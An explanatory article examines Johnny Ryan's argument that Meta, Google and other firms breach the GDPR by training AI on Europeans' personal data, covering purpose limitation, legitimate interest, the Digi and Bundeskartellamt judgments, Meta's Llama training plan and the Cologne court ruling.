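# Johnny Ryan on technology companies training AI on Europeans' personal data

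## Who Johnny Ryan is and what European law says about personal data

Johnny Ryan is the director of Enforce, the unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) that investigates technology companies and brings legal cases against them. ICCL is a human rights organisation in Dublin, founded in 1976 by Kader Asmal, Mary Robinson (later President of Ireland) and others. Ryan used to work in the industry he now criticises. According to *Johnny Ryan*, a profile by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's own institutions, he worked in online advertising technology and was chief innovation officer of The Irish Times and chief policy officer of Brave, which makes a web browser that blocks advertising trackers. He left Brave for ICCL in August 2020.

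Ryan became known for his complaints about real-time bidding, the automated auctions that fill advertising space on web pages. When a page loads, the auction system sends information about the visitor, such as what the person is reading and on what device, to many companies that may want to bid. Ryan objected that nobody controls what those companies do with the information afterwards. According to ICCL (2020), his disclosures set off investigations of Google and of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the trade body that, with Google, writes the rules for much of the market. ICCL says Enforce's later results include a European Court of Justice judgment against a tracking-industry body over consent pop-ups.

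Ryan's position on AI is close to his position on advertising. He summarizes it in *The EU has let US tech giants run riot* (Riekeles and Ryan, 2025), an opinion article written with Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre, a think tank, and first published in The Guardian. He argues that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI hold AI training data that they gained by breaching European data protection law. For him, the central rule of that law is that a company may not take data people gave for one purpose and use it for an unrelated one. He wants regulators, above all Ireland's, to enforce existing law and strip the companies of the advantage this data gives them, which he expects would also make room for European competitors.

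### Personal data and the companies responsible for it

Europe's law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018. *AI Meets the GDPR* notes that the law aims both to protect people and to let personal data move freely within Europe. It covers the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and binds companies elsewhere that offer services to people there.

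Personal data means any information about a living person who can be identified from it, directly or indirectly. The information does not have to be secret. A public post under someone's own name is personal data, and so is a holiday photo with a recognisable face, or a comment about a neighbour who has never had an account. "Processing" is defined just as broadly. The glossary in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) begins its definition with "doing something with the personal data", and goes on to list collecting, storing, altering, combining and erasing it. Copying public posts into a training set is clearly processing.

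The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for that use. Meta is the controller for what it does with posts on Facebook. A developer that scrapes the same posts from the web also becomes a controller, with its own duties to people who may never have heard of it.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires every controller to use personal data lawfully, fairly and openly. The controller must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. Lawyers call this rule purpose limitation, and Ryan rests most of his argument on it. The controller may take only the data it needs, must keep that data accurate and secure, and must not hold it in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. It must also be able to show that it complies. The maximum fine for serious breaches is 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

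Some of these principles fit badly with how developers build large AI models, a problem Hacker (2026) examines in detail. A company that wants as much text as it can get will struggle to show that it took only what it needed. But France's regulator has accepted that a very large training set does not by itself break the rule against taking more than necessary, so compliance depends largely on what the developer can justify.

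### Consent and legitimate interest

Besides following the principles, a controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Article 6 offers six:

- the person has consented;
- the use is necessary for a contract with the person;
- the law obliges the controller to do it;
- it is necessary to protect someone's life;
- it is necessary for a public task;
- it is necessary for a legitimate interest of the controller or someone else, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

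A private company training a general-purpose model could realistically rely on one of two legal bases, consent or legitimate interest. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* calls legitimate interest the only basis that could apply. That is persuasive for a developer that scrapes the open web and has no practical way to ask millions of strangers for consent, but less so for a social network, which can ask each member through their account.

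Consent under the GDPR is opt-in. The person must agree by a clear act, knowing what the agreement covers and free to refuse, and may withdraw consent later. Legitimate interest works as an opt-out, where the company goes ahead unless the person objects. If someone never sees the notice, or sees it and does nothing, their data therefore goes into the model under legitimate interest but not under consent.

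To rely on legitimate interest, a company must pass a three-step test. First, it must name a real and lawful interest, such as building a conversational assistant. Second, it must show that it needs the personal data for this and could not reasonably manage with less, or with none. Third, it must weigh its interest against the effect on the people concerned, taking into account whether they could have expected such a use. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, accepted that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest if they pass all three steps. Privacy International doubts that indiscriminate scraping can pass, in part because hardly anyone who posted online before 2022 could have foreseen the training of language models. Meta's plan to train on its European users' posts led to a dispute over the test.

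Article 21 provides the opt-out through the right to object. A person must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. For direct marketing, the right is unconditional. In practice, a company may offer a simple form and honour every request, which is more than the article requires. Even then, a user can object to the use of their own account's data but may not know about a photo of them that a friend has posted.

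Data on health, sexuality, religion, political opinions and similar matters has stronger protection. Article 9 forbids the use of this special category data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly" made the data public. Legitimate interest is not an exception, so a company that relies on it for ordinary posts also needs one of these exceptions to use a post about a cancer diagnosis. Any large collection of posts will contain many like that, and the developer cannot easily separate them out. The problem has grown with AI agents that connect to people's email and health apps. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that several companies had promised not to train on special category data, and that its talks on the subject were continuing.

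A company with a valid legal basis must still follow the principles in Article 5. It can have a legitimate interest in building a model and still break the law by training the model on data it collected for an incompatible purpose. Critics of AI training therefore challenge the same practice on different grounds. The rules may also change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would make it easier to use personal data for AI without consent. It was still a proposal in late November 2026, when *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reported on opposition to it in Ireland.

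### From a post to a model

Developers collect text with scrapers, programs that download pages from news sites, blogs and social media, or take it from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl. A company that runs a platform can copy what its users have written. Software cuts the text into short pieces, and the model learns by predicting each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve later predictions. Image models learn in a similar way from photos, usually paired with their captions. The finished model contains no separate record of a particular post, because each post slightly changes many weights that millions of other texts also change. Deleting a post from the training set therefore does not change the finished model. The developer can train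 again without the post, which is very expensive, or filter the model's answers, which hides the information but does not remove it. Researchers are also working on "unlearning", further training meant to cancel the effect of chosen data, but it is hard to verify that nothing remains. A model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training text, which Privacy International calls regurgitation.

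The timing of an objection therefore matters a great deal. Before training, the company can honour it by leaving the data out. Afterwards, much depends on whether the model counts as personal data, because if it does, the right to erasure may apply to the model as well as the training files. The first question the Irish regulator put to the EDPB was when a model counts as anonymous (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The EDPB answered that regulators must judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from a model, and that a model falls outside the GDPR only if that likelihood is insignificant.

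### Who enforces the law

Each country has its own data protection regulator. When a company operates across borders, the regulator in the country where it has its main European establishment takes the lead. Most of the largest US technology companies chose Ireland, although Amazon is in Luxembourg. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is therefore the lead regulator for Meta, Google and many others, on behalf of users across the EU. Ryan gave this as his reason for joining ICCL in 2020: "Big tech's data use across the EU is regulated from Dublin."

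Much of the contact between the Data Protection Commission (DPC) and AI developers is supervision, a voluntary process in which a company presents a product before launch and the DPC recommends changes. In March 2025, for instance, LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to train its own models on European members' data from that November. *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes a review that identified risks and produced recommendations. Supervision can also stop a practice outright. In December 2026 the DPC announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages, a practice it considers a breach of the GDPR.

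A formal inquiry can end in a finding of infringement, a binding order and a fine. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the commission fined TikTok €530 million for sending users' data to China and opened an inquiry into the social network X's use of Europeans' personal data to train generative AI. Ryan nevertheless considers Ireland's enforcement record "dismal".

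The EDPB can overrule the lead regulator. At the end of a cross-border inquiry, the DPC sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. Often they agree, as they did in the case covered by the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset*, which ended in November 2022 with a reprimand and an order to Meta. If they object and the DPC does not accept their objections, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which can settle it by a two-thirds majority. The DPC must then issue a final decision that follows the ruling. In a dispute over Meta's personalised advertising, the DPC was ready to accept that Meta's contract with its users could be the legal basis, but the EDPB rejected that view. In January 2023 the DPC fined Meta €390 million, far more than it had first proposed.

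This procedure requires a draft decision. If the lead regulator opens no inquiry, the others have nothing to object to and must use an urgency procedure instead. It allows a national regulator to impose measures in its own territory for up to three months and to ask the EDPB for a binding ruling. The EDPB also issues opinions on general questions, such as its December 2024 opinion on AI models, which contains criteria for regulators to apply but no decision about any particular company.

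### Ryan, ICCL and noyb

The DPC asked for that opinion after a series of complaints from noyb, as EDRi's *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025) explains. EDRi is a network of European digital rights groups that includes noyb. noyb is a Vienna organisation, separate from Ryan and ICCL, founded by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer whose court cases ended two agreements on sending personal data from the EU to the United States. Its complaints against Meta's AI training centre on whether Meta can rely on legitimate interest, while Ryan's published case rests mainly on purpose limitation.

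The two groups often agree. Both signed an open letter about Meta's advertising, which Digital Watch's *Open letter targets Meta ad practices* covers, and both oppose loosening the GDPR for AI. They use different terms, which helps tell them apart. Schrems warns of an AI data "land grab" in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). Ryan's phrase is "data free-for-all", which ICCL used to describe Meta's internal systems in a 2022 letter to the European Commission.

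ICCL lists the GDPR, competition law and the advertising industry among Ryan's subjects at Enforce, and gives AI regulation to his colleague there, Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow.

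## His main argument: data given for one purpose may not be reused for another

Ryan's complaint about AI training grew out of an older one about how large companies use personal data internally. He argues that Meta and Google pool the data from their many services and use it however they like. In his view this breaks the purpose limitation rule, and so does training AI on the pooled data. He has good legal support for the rule and some striking evidence about Meta, but extending the argument to AI training is harder.

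### The compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) makes two demands. A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and it must not process the data further in a way that is incompatible with them. A new purpose is therefore not always unlawful. If the person consents to the new use, or a law provides for it, the company may go ahead. Otherwise, under Article 6(4), it must consider:

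- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether it includes special category data;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The list is open-ended, and the article does not rank the factors. Article 5 also treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards, but a commercial chatbot fits neither category well.

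Ryan cites a ruling on this test by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The case, *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (C-77/21, 2022), concerned Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server fault in April 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, then forgot to delete the copy. Nearly 18 months later, an "ethical hacker", who looks for security flaws to report them, got access to data on about 322,000 people. Hungary's regulator fined Digi 100 million forint (about €248,000) for breaching purpose limitation and the rule against keeping data too long.

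The court held that anything a company does with data after collecting it counts as "further" processing, including copying it to another database. If the purpose has changed, there must be a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the old purpose and the new use, and the use must not depart from what customers could legitimately expect. The court added that this requirement leaves companies "a degree of flexibility". Digi's tests had such a link, because errors in the database could disrupt the service customers had paid for. Halász recounts in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the Budapest court then struck out the finding that Digi had breached purpose limitation. Digi had still kept the copy too long, and the regulator reduced the fine to 80 million forint.

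Ryan cites the case to support his claim that the GDPR prohibits any later processing unless it is compatible with the original purpose. He states the rule fairly, but the paragraph he cites only defines the word "further", and he does not mention that the court saw no obstacle to the reuse itself. He would find more support in another part of the judgment, where the court said that a company must identify its purposes no later than when it collects the data, and state them clearly.

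### The California documents

Ryan's main evidence comes from a lawsuit that began in Northern California in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. ICCL reviewed thousands of pages of unsealed documents from the case. Ryan presented them in a letter of 17 November 2022 to Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president, which ICCL published as *Meta’s internal use of data and the DMA* (2022).

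The users' lawyers wanted to know what data Meta held about several of their clients. After long delays, the court appointed a special master, an outside official who supervised Meta's disclosure of evidence. In December 2021 he ordered Meta to describe 149 internal data systems, including the main functions of each and which parts of the business used it. Meta's lawyers replied in January 2022 with a 36-page table that gave the same answer for all 149 systems, that Facebook had "not previously compiled" this information when it made inventories of its systems. Meta had already spent a year reviewing its uses of data. Its lawyers later explained that a single system might have several uses, and that Meta would have to investigate each one to find out whether it stored identifiable data.

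In February 2022 the special master said that someone must have a diagram of where the data was. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineer at Meta, replied that diagrams of what data flowed through a system were rare, and that the code was often "its own design document". His fellow engineer Steven Elia discussed 55 systems that might hold the plaintiffs' data. He said each had engineers who knew it well, but even they might not know all the ways other teams used it. In March another witness, Mike Clark, said that in some cases no human could understand what was happening to the data.

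Clark also described two systems for controlling data. Ryan objects that Meta's examples covered only processing triggered by a user's own action, and that the controls, according to Meta's lawyers, did not apply everywhere. He contrasts this with the care Meta took over outsiders. Testimony from June 2022 said Meta had designed the identifiers it shares with app developers so that developers could not easily merge data from several apps, which means it evidently knew how to keep data apart.

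Ryan reads the 149 identical answers as an admission that Meta does not know what its systems do with people's data. The answers don't establish that, because a company may have no central description of its systems while the teams that run them know what they do. Meta was also resisting disclosure, as Ryan says in the letter, so its unhelpful table is weak evidence of ignorance. In February 2023 the judge ordered Meta and its law firm to pay about $925,000 over their conduct. The testimony is better evidence because it is specific and the witnesses broadly agree, though it too suited a company that wanted to hand over less. Meta agreed to settle the case for $725 million in December 2022, so no trial tested any of this.

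### Ryan's two conclusions and Meta's reply

Ryan concluded, first, that Meta could not comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which had entered into force that month. Unless users consent, Article 5(2) forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from a core service, such as Facebook, with data from their other services, or from using it in those services. A company that cannot say which teams use which data cannot keep the data from its services separate. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for breaching Article 5(2), but the decision concerned the choice Meta gave users between paying and accepting personalised advertising, not whether Meta could trace its data.

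He also concluded that Meta infringed every principle in Article 5 of the GDPR. He argued that it breached purpose limitation because a company that cannot list its purposes has not specified them, and its users cannot anticipate what it will do. The weak point in this argument is that he had not seen the record of processing, including its purposes, that Article 30 requires companies to keep. Ryan urged the Commission to obtain Meta's record, which he suspected was incomplete or did not exist.

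A Meta spokesperson responded, in RTÉ's *Civil liberties council accuses Meta of misusing data*, that the company had built one of the most comprehensive privacy programmes, had invested heavily in "extensive data controls", and would work with European regulators to comply with the new rules. The spokesperson did not address the 149 systems in the reported statement.

### What has changed since 2022

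The testimony is more than four years old, and Meta has since described new controls. In August 2024, Meta (2024) presented Policy Zones, a system it built to enforce purpose limitation. Its earlier methods checked permissions at each point of access, or traced where data came from and set permissions along the route. Both required engineers to audit many separate stores of data. With Policy Zones, the restrictions follow the data as programs process and move it. For example, the system could stop a program from copying a table labeled for security use only into an advertising database. According to Meta (2025), Policy Zones was widely used by July 2025 in its batch processing systems, which process stored data in bulk. Companies usually prepare AI training sets this way, so the controls could matter for training too.

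An outsider cannot tell from these accounts how much data the restrictions cover, or whether AI training counts as a separate purpose. In the talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, Meta privacy engineer Marsala (2025) discussed approaches that had failed. Still, Ryan can no longer assume that the "data anarchy" he described in 2022 persists unchanged. Meta told Fortune (2024) that it had spent more than €5 billion on privacy.

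On 26 November 2025, Austria's Supreme Court ruled against Meta in a case that Max Schrems had brought in 2014. noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* reports that Meta had to give Schrems all the data it held about him by the end of the year and specify its sources, recipients and purposes. Until then, Meta had pointed ordinary users to a download tool and its general privacy policy. The court rejected Meta's claim that trade secrets justified withholding information, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and Meta told Reuters that it was reviewing the ruling. If Meta can trace every item to a purpose, Ryan's description of 2022 is out of date. Otherwise, he has better evidence than the California documents, because European law requires this disclosure and it concerns one person's actual data.

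### The complaint against Google

Ryan had accused Google of the same thing before he joined ICCL, in a complaint he made to the DPC on 16 March 2020 while at Brave. According to Brave's *Formal GDPR complaint against Google’s internal data free-for-all*, he had spent six months asking Google what it did with his data, as the GDPR entitles anyone to do, and had received no proper answer. Brave also published a study, *Inside the Black Box*, based on documents that Google had written for business clients, developers, lawmakers and users. The study listed hundreds of purposes that Brave considered too vague to limit anything.

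Vague purposes can break the rule by themselves, since Article 5 requires purposes to be specified. But the study relied on Google's descriptions of its practices and could not show which data moved between which services. Ryan has no evidence about Google equivalent to the Meta engineers' testimony. Riekeles and Ryan's November 2025 article cites US court documents only for Meta, then extends the charge to "other similar companies". Ryan has also said, in connection with a complaint by the American privacy group EPIC to the US Federal Trade Commission, that Google had known of a security flaw in its advertising system for at least a decade. That complaint concerns data leaving Google, not reuse inside the company.

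### From the data free-for-all to AI

The 2022 letter does not mention AI training. Ryan made the connection in late 2025. In the article with Riekeles, he warned that the Digital Omnibus would let Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft "legitimise years of ill-gotten data gains" by making it easier to claim that their training data were legal. In his own Guardian column that December, he argued that the data free-for-all is illegal in Europe and lets companies train AI on everyone's data.

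The argument applies better to some of these companies than to others. It fits Meta and Google, which have for many years held data that people gave them to use a social network or an email account. OpenAI gathered much of its early training text from the web in order to train models, so there was arguably no change of purpose to test under Article 6(4). Scraping may still be unlawful because it lacks a legal basis or because nobody told the people concerned, but those are separate objections. Purpose limitation applies more naturally to what people type into ChatGPT, if OpenAI collected it to answer them and later trains on it.

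### A Facebook post from 2012

Suppose a woman in Lyon wrote a public Facebook post in 2012 about finishing her first half-marathon despite her asthma. In 2025 Meta puts the post into a training set for its language models. The GDPR did not exist in 2012, but the 1995 directive it replaced contained the same rule about reusing data for another purpose.

Meta could first deny that the purpose has changed. Facebook said in its 2012 data policy that it might use people's information for internal operations such as research and service improvement, and an AI assistant inside Facebook could count as an improvement. But in their 2013 guidance on purpose limitation, European regulators gave "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague. If AI training is a new purpose, Meta has to pass the compatibility test.

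Meta would say that the post and the assistant belong to the same service, and that the model needs examples of how Europeans write. That link is looser than the one in the Digi case, where customers needed a working database to get their internet connection. Facebook displayed the woman's post for years without a language model. Meta has also released some of its models for anyone to download, so her post may help to build products unrelated to Facebook.

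Context is more evenly balanced. She chose to make the post public and knew strangers could read it, but she could hardly have expected it to be used to train a general-purpose language model, which did not yet exist. Meta can reply that it told users about its plan before training began. However, if a later notice were enough, a company could change its purposes whenever it liked by announcing the change, and the rule would give people very little protection.

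Because the post mentions asthma, it is special category data, which counts against reuse even if she "manifestly" made it public. Meta's strongest point is that the reuse is unlikely to affect her much. Her post is one of billions, and the model will probably never repeat it or influence any decision about her. Filters and the chance to object reduce the risk further, but they help less if someone stopped using Facebook in 2014 and never saw the notice. If she objects after training, Meta cannot simply remove the post from the model.

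Reusing the post looks difficult for Meta to justify, because the CJEU asks for a close link and respect for people's expectations, and Meta's case is weakest on both. A regulator could still disagree if it gave more weight to the small effect on any one person. According to Halász, the Budapest court in the Digi case thought meeting even one of the factors might be enough. That is a generous reading, since the CJEU told national courts to take all five into account.

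The answer would be different if she had written the post after Meta announced clearly that it would train AI on public posts, because training would then have been one of the purposes for which Meta collected it. The CJEU says that compatibility matters only when the purposes differ, so Meta would not need to pass that test, though it would still need a legal basis. Ryan's argument is therefore strongest against the reuse of old data that companies already hold, and weakens as they rewrite their notices and collect new data under them.

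### Do poor records make the training unlawful?

Ryan moves too quickly when he makes the broader claim that the free-for-all itself makes AI training illegal. Poor records may breach Article 30 and the duty to demonstrate compliance, but they do not show that a particular training set contains data the company was not allowed to use. In the Digi case, the company had lost track of a database for well over a year, yet the Budapest court still found that it had respected purpose limitation. Digi broke a separate rule by keeping the database too long.

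Meta's 2025 plan is also much more specific than the uses in the California documents. As the law firm Slaughter and May described at the time, the plan named both the data, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the purpose, training Meta's language models. One can still argue that this purpose is incompatible with the original one, as in the half-marathon example.

Ryan could answer that Meta bears the burden of proof. Article 5(2) requires it to be able to show that it complies, so if it cannot trace its data, it cannot prove that private or wrongly combined data stayed out of the training set. This argument is stronger than the one he published, and it gives a regulator a good reason to inspect the training set. The findings would depend on how Meta's systems work now, which the 2022 testimony cannot establish.

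### How precise must the purpose be?

AI developers object more generally that a company building a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it, and that if the law required such a list, nobody could lawfully train one on personal data. France's regulator, the CNIL, largely accepted this in its recommendations of February 2025, which said that a developer who cannot define every future application may instead describe the type of system and give examples of its main functions. The flexibility that the CJEU allowed in the Digi case also supports the developers' argument.

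Critics can reply that "developing AI" is little more informative than "improving our services" was. A model might translate recipes or sort job applicants, and someone might accept the first use but object to the second. One solution is to treat training and each later use as separate purposes. A company would describe the model in general terms when training it, then name a precise purpose for each product that processes personal data.

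Much of Ryan's argument still applies even under the CNIL's approach. That approach lets a developer describe a new purpose less precisely, but it does not make that purpose compatible with the one for which someone posted on Facebook in 2012.

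## Meta's training plan and the dispute over legitimate interest

A company that reuses data for a compatible purpose still needs a legal basis for doing so. Meta chose legitimate interest for training its models on Europeans' public posts, and the public dispute since 2024 has mostly been about that choice. Ryan has played little part in it. The complaints and lawsuits came from noyb and consumer associations. Neither Ryan nor ICCL appears to have filed a complaint about the plan or published a detailed argument about legitimate interest.

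### From the first notice to the start of training

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it wanted to train its large language model, Llama, on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. In May it notified users that the change would take effect on 26 June. The Journal (2024) reported that anyone who objected had to explain why on a form and then enter a code sent by email. The DPC said at the time that Meta had addressed its enquiries.

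On 6 June noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, including Ireland, Germany, France and Norway (Harte, 2024, *NOYB lodges 11 EU Complaints About How Personal Data will be Used*). It asked them to act urgently because Meta had said that objections would only apply to future training. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the DPC's request. *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* (Law360, 2024) reports that this left the company "disappointed".

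That September the DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models. It asked about anonymity, legitimate interest, and what follows if a company built its model with unlawfully processed data, as Matheson's *EDPB publishes eagerly anticipated opinion on AI models* explains. In December the EDPB answered that regulators could go as far as ordering such a company to delete the model. It also described measures that could help a company pass the legitimate interest test, such as an unconditional opt-out and a delay between collecting data and training on it. The EDPB avoided special category data altogether, as Freshfields' *Navigating GDPR risks in AI* points out.

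Meta relaunched the plan in April 2025. The Irish Times' *Meta to begin using public Facebook, Instagram data to train AI* (2025) reported that Meta would leave out private messages and the data of under-18s. The new plan included public comments, although the DPC had said in 2024 that Meta would not use them. On 14 May noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter threatening an injunction. Meta replied that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025).

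On 21 May the DPC published a statement on the safeguards Meta had added. On 23 May the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a German consumer association's application to stop the training (case 15 UKl 2/25). Within a week of the DPC's statement, Hamburg's data protection regulator also dropped the urgent proceedings it had opened to block the use of Germans' data for at least three months. Meta began training on 27 May.

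Commentators disagreed about what the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had decided. ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, from an American law and economics think tank, inferred from the DPC's statement that the regulator did not object to legitimate interest. A week earlier, noyb had not heard of any "green light". The *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists improvements, including an objection form that works inside the apps, but does not state that Meta passes the legitimate interest test. The regulator has also said that its engagement with companies gives them no "carte blanche or advance approval", according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC’s Annual Report 2024*.

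### Does Meta have a lawful interest, and does it need the posts?

To rely on legitimate interest, a company must pass all three steps of a test: a lawful interest, necessity and balancing. On the first, Meta argued that Llama must be trained on Europeans' posts to reflect their "languages, geography and cultural references", as quoted in ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. The Cologne court accepted the development of generative AI as a legitimate economic interest. It also found that Meta had stated the interest clearly, according to Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a detailed account by a law firm that welcomes the ruling.

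In its Irish complaint, noyb (2024) argued that Meta had not named any interest. In its revised privacy policy, Meta referred to developing "artificial intelligence technology" for its products and for third parties. According to noyb, this describes a technical means and could cover anything from a photo filter to credit scoring. The group added that making money is not in itself a legitimate interest.

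Meta probably passes this step. The objection about money became weaker in October 2024, when the CJEU ruled in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The court held that a commercial interest can qualify as long as it is lawful. The objection to vagueness was fair in 2024, but it became weaker once Meta said which public content it would use and that it would train language models with it.

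Necessity is harder for Meta to show. In its 2023 judgment on Meta's advertising, the CJEU asked whether a company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by means that intrude less on people's rights. noyb says Meta could ask for consent, and that data from 10% of its users would be enough to teach a model Europe's languages. On noyb's figure of roughly 400 million European users, that would be about 40 million people. noyb also says OpenAI and the French company Mistral built better models than Meta's without access to social media data.

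The Cologne court consulted Hamburg's regulator, which also doubted that Meta needed so much data, according to Taylor Wessing, a law firm whose observer attended the hearing. The court disagreed and considered broad, representative European data essential.

noyb gives no evidence for its 10%, and people who volunteer their posts may not write like those who don't. But its comparison with other developers is awkward for Meta. If the aim is a model that writes good Polish or Portuguese, books and websites may be enough. If the aim is a model that understands how Poles joke with their friends, social media posts are much harder to replace. A regulator would have to decide which aim Meta is really pursuing before it could decide what Meta needs.

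### The balance and the 2023 advertising judgment

Meta's critics rely heavily on that advertising judgment, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). It arose from an order by Germany's competition authority against Meta's practice of combining Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites. The CJEU held that people who use a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, and that their interests therefore outweighed Meta's.

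noyb argues that AI training is even harder to defend. Users at least knew that Facebook made its money from advertising, whereas nobody who joined in 2007 expected to help train a language model.

But the two practices differ in ways that help Meta. The advertising system followed people around the web and built profiles of them to choose what they would see. Training uses posts that are already public, and the developer has no interest in any particular author. The judgment comes closer to the AI dispute when it addresses Meta's claimed interest in improving its product. The court doubted that this could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of the processing and what users could expect. An AI assistant is arguably a product improvement, although the court was again considering the tracking data.

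Meta responds mainly by pointing to its safeguards. The Cologne court found that an average user could easily object or make posts private, and that six weeks' notice gave them enough time to decide. Meta also removed details such as phone and credit card numbers and broke the text into unstructured pieces, which the court thought made identifying a person unlikely. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from the Hamburg regulator, confirms that users no longer had to give a reason for objecting.

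Some of noyb's 2024 complaint is therefore out of date. In it, noyb criticized the old objection form at length. It also assumed that Meta would use non-public posts, because Meta's published explanation ruled out only private messages. The DPC, however, had already said that Meta would use only public posts.

Other objections remained after the changes. Hamburg's regulator argued in Cologne that removing credit card numbers should count little in Meta's favor, because Meta had never needed them. It also said that a post visible only to people who log in is not truly public, and that people who wrote old posts could not have foreseen this use. Its notice mentions that Meta trains on people's conversations with its chatbots and gives them no way to object. noyb adds that Meta can hardly recall a Llama model once people have downloaded it.

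Whether users must opt in or opt out matters a great deal, because most people do nothing. Taylor Wessing expects that many users would never actively consent and most would never opt out. Meta's case is much stronger for active users who saw the notice and kept posting publicly than for people who have not opened the app for years.

### Sensitive posts and people without accounts

Special category data poses a separate problem because legitimate interest does not satisfy Article 9. Simon McGarr, an Irish solicitor, made this point to The Journal in May 2024 and gave posts about sexual orientation and medical conditions as examples.

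The Cologne court held that users who publish such facts about themselves have "manifestly" made them public, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9. It also held that when someone else publishes them, Article 9 does not apply to AI training in the same way, because the developer is looking for general patterns and not for information about a particular person. The court drew on *Google Spain*, the CJEU's 2014 ruling on Google search, and concluded that the person concerned has to ask for removal.

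Both answers are open to challenge under the advertising judgment. In it, the CJEU said that users make data manifestly public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand, "with full knowledge of the facts", to show it to an unlimited number of people. Someone who left an old post on a default setting may not have made that choice. The CJEU also said that the ban on using special category data applies whether or not the company is looking for such data, which is hard to reconcile with the Cologne court's second answer. The comparison with a search engine is also weak because Google can stop showing a link when someone asks, but Meta cannot remove one photo's influence from a finished model.

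People who never joined Facebook or Instagram have the least control. A grandmother without an account may appear in dozens of public family photos, with her name in the captions, but she receives no notification. Her grandson's objection for his own account does not cover the photos her daughter posted. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes a separate form through which people without an account can object, but she would first have to know that the photos exist, and the Hamburg regulator says the form requires more detailed information and supporting documents.

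This weakens Meta's position in the balancing test, because the safeguard the court valued most, an easy way to object, hardly helps her. Meta's remaining defence is that the model is unlikely to reveal anything about her. That may well be true of most family photos, but it is less reassuring if a caption mentions her dementia.

### The competition claim and the limits of the Cologne ruling

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW also argued that Meta was breaking the DMA by putting Facebook and Instagram data into the same training set. The court read the DMA's ban on combining data narrowly, as a ban on linking the same person's data across services. It held that Meta was not doing this when it added de-identified posts from both services to an unstructured collection. This reading fits if the ban is meant only to prevent richer profiles of individuals, but it fits less well if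 the ban is also meant to stop a dominant company from using one service's data to strengthen another, which is Ryan's concern.

The court ruled in urgent proceedings, which decide only whether to stop something temporarily. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg regulator, told Computer Weekly that the final ruling could be different and that he was "quite sure" the CJEU would eventually decide the matter (*Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*). He had withdrawn his own proceedings but still thought the training should stop. In mid-2025 the association was still considering whether to pursue its main case.

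### What Ryan's argument would add

In November 2025, six months after training began, ICCL's web page on Meta listed no release about the training plan. Its entries from spring 2025 are about a gag order against former Facebook employee Sarah Wynn-Williams and the European Parliament's choice of the AI model Claude for its historical archive.

Ryan came closest to the dispute in January 2025, when he commented on a case about special category data. The EDPB had ordered the DPC to investigate how Meta used such data, and the DPC had sued to have the order annulled. When an EU court dismissed the DPC's case, Ryan said in ICCL's *European Court decision today repudiates Irish Data Protection Commission posture* (2025) that the court had repudiated the regulator's "posture toward Big Tech" under its previous commissioner. Although the case was not about AI, an investigation could show whether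 Meta can separate sensitive data from the rest, and noyb cited the same EDPB order in its complaint about training. The article that Riekeles and Ryan published in November 2025 condemns the companies' use of data for AI but does not discuss Meta's plan or legitimate interest.

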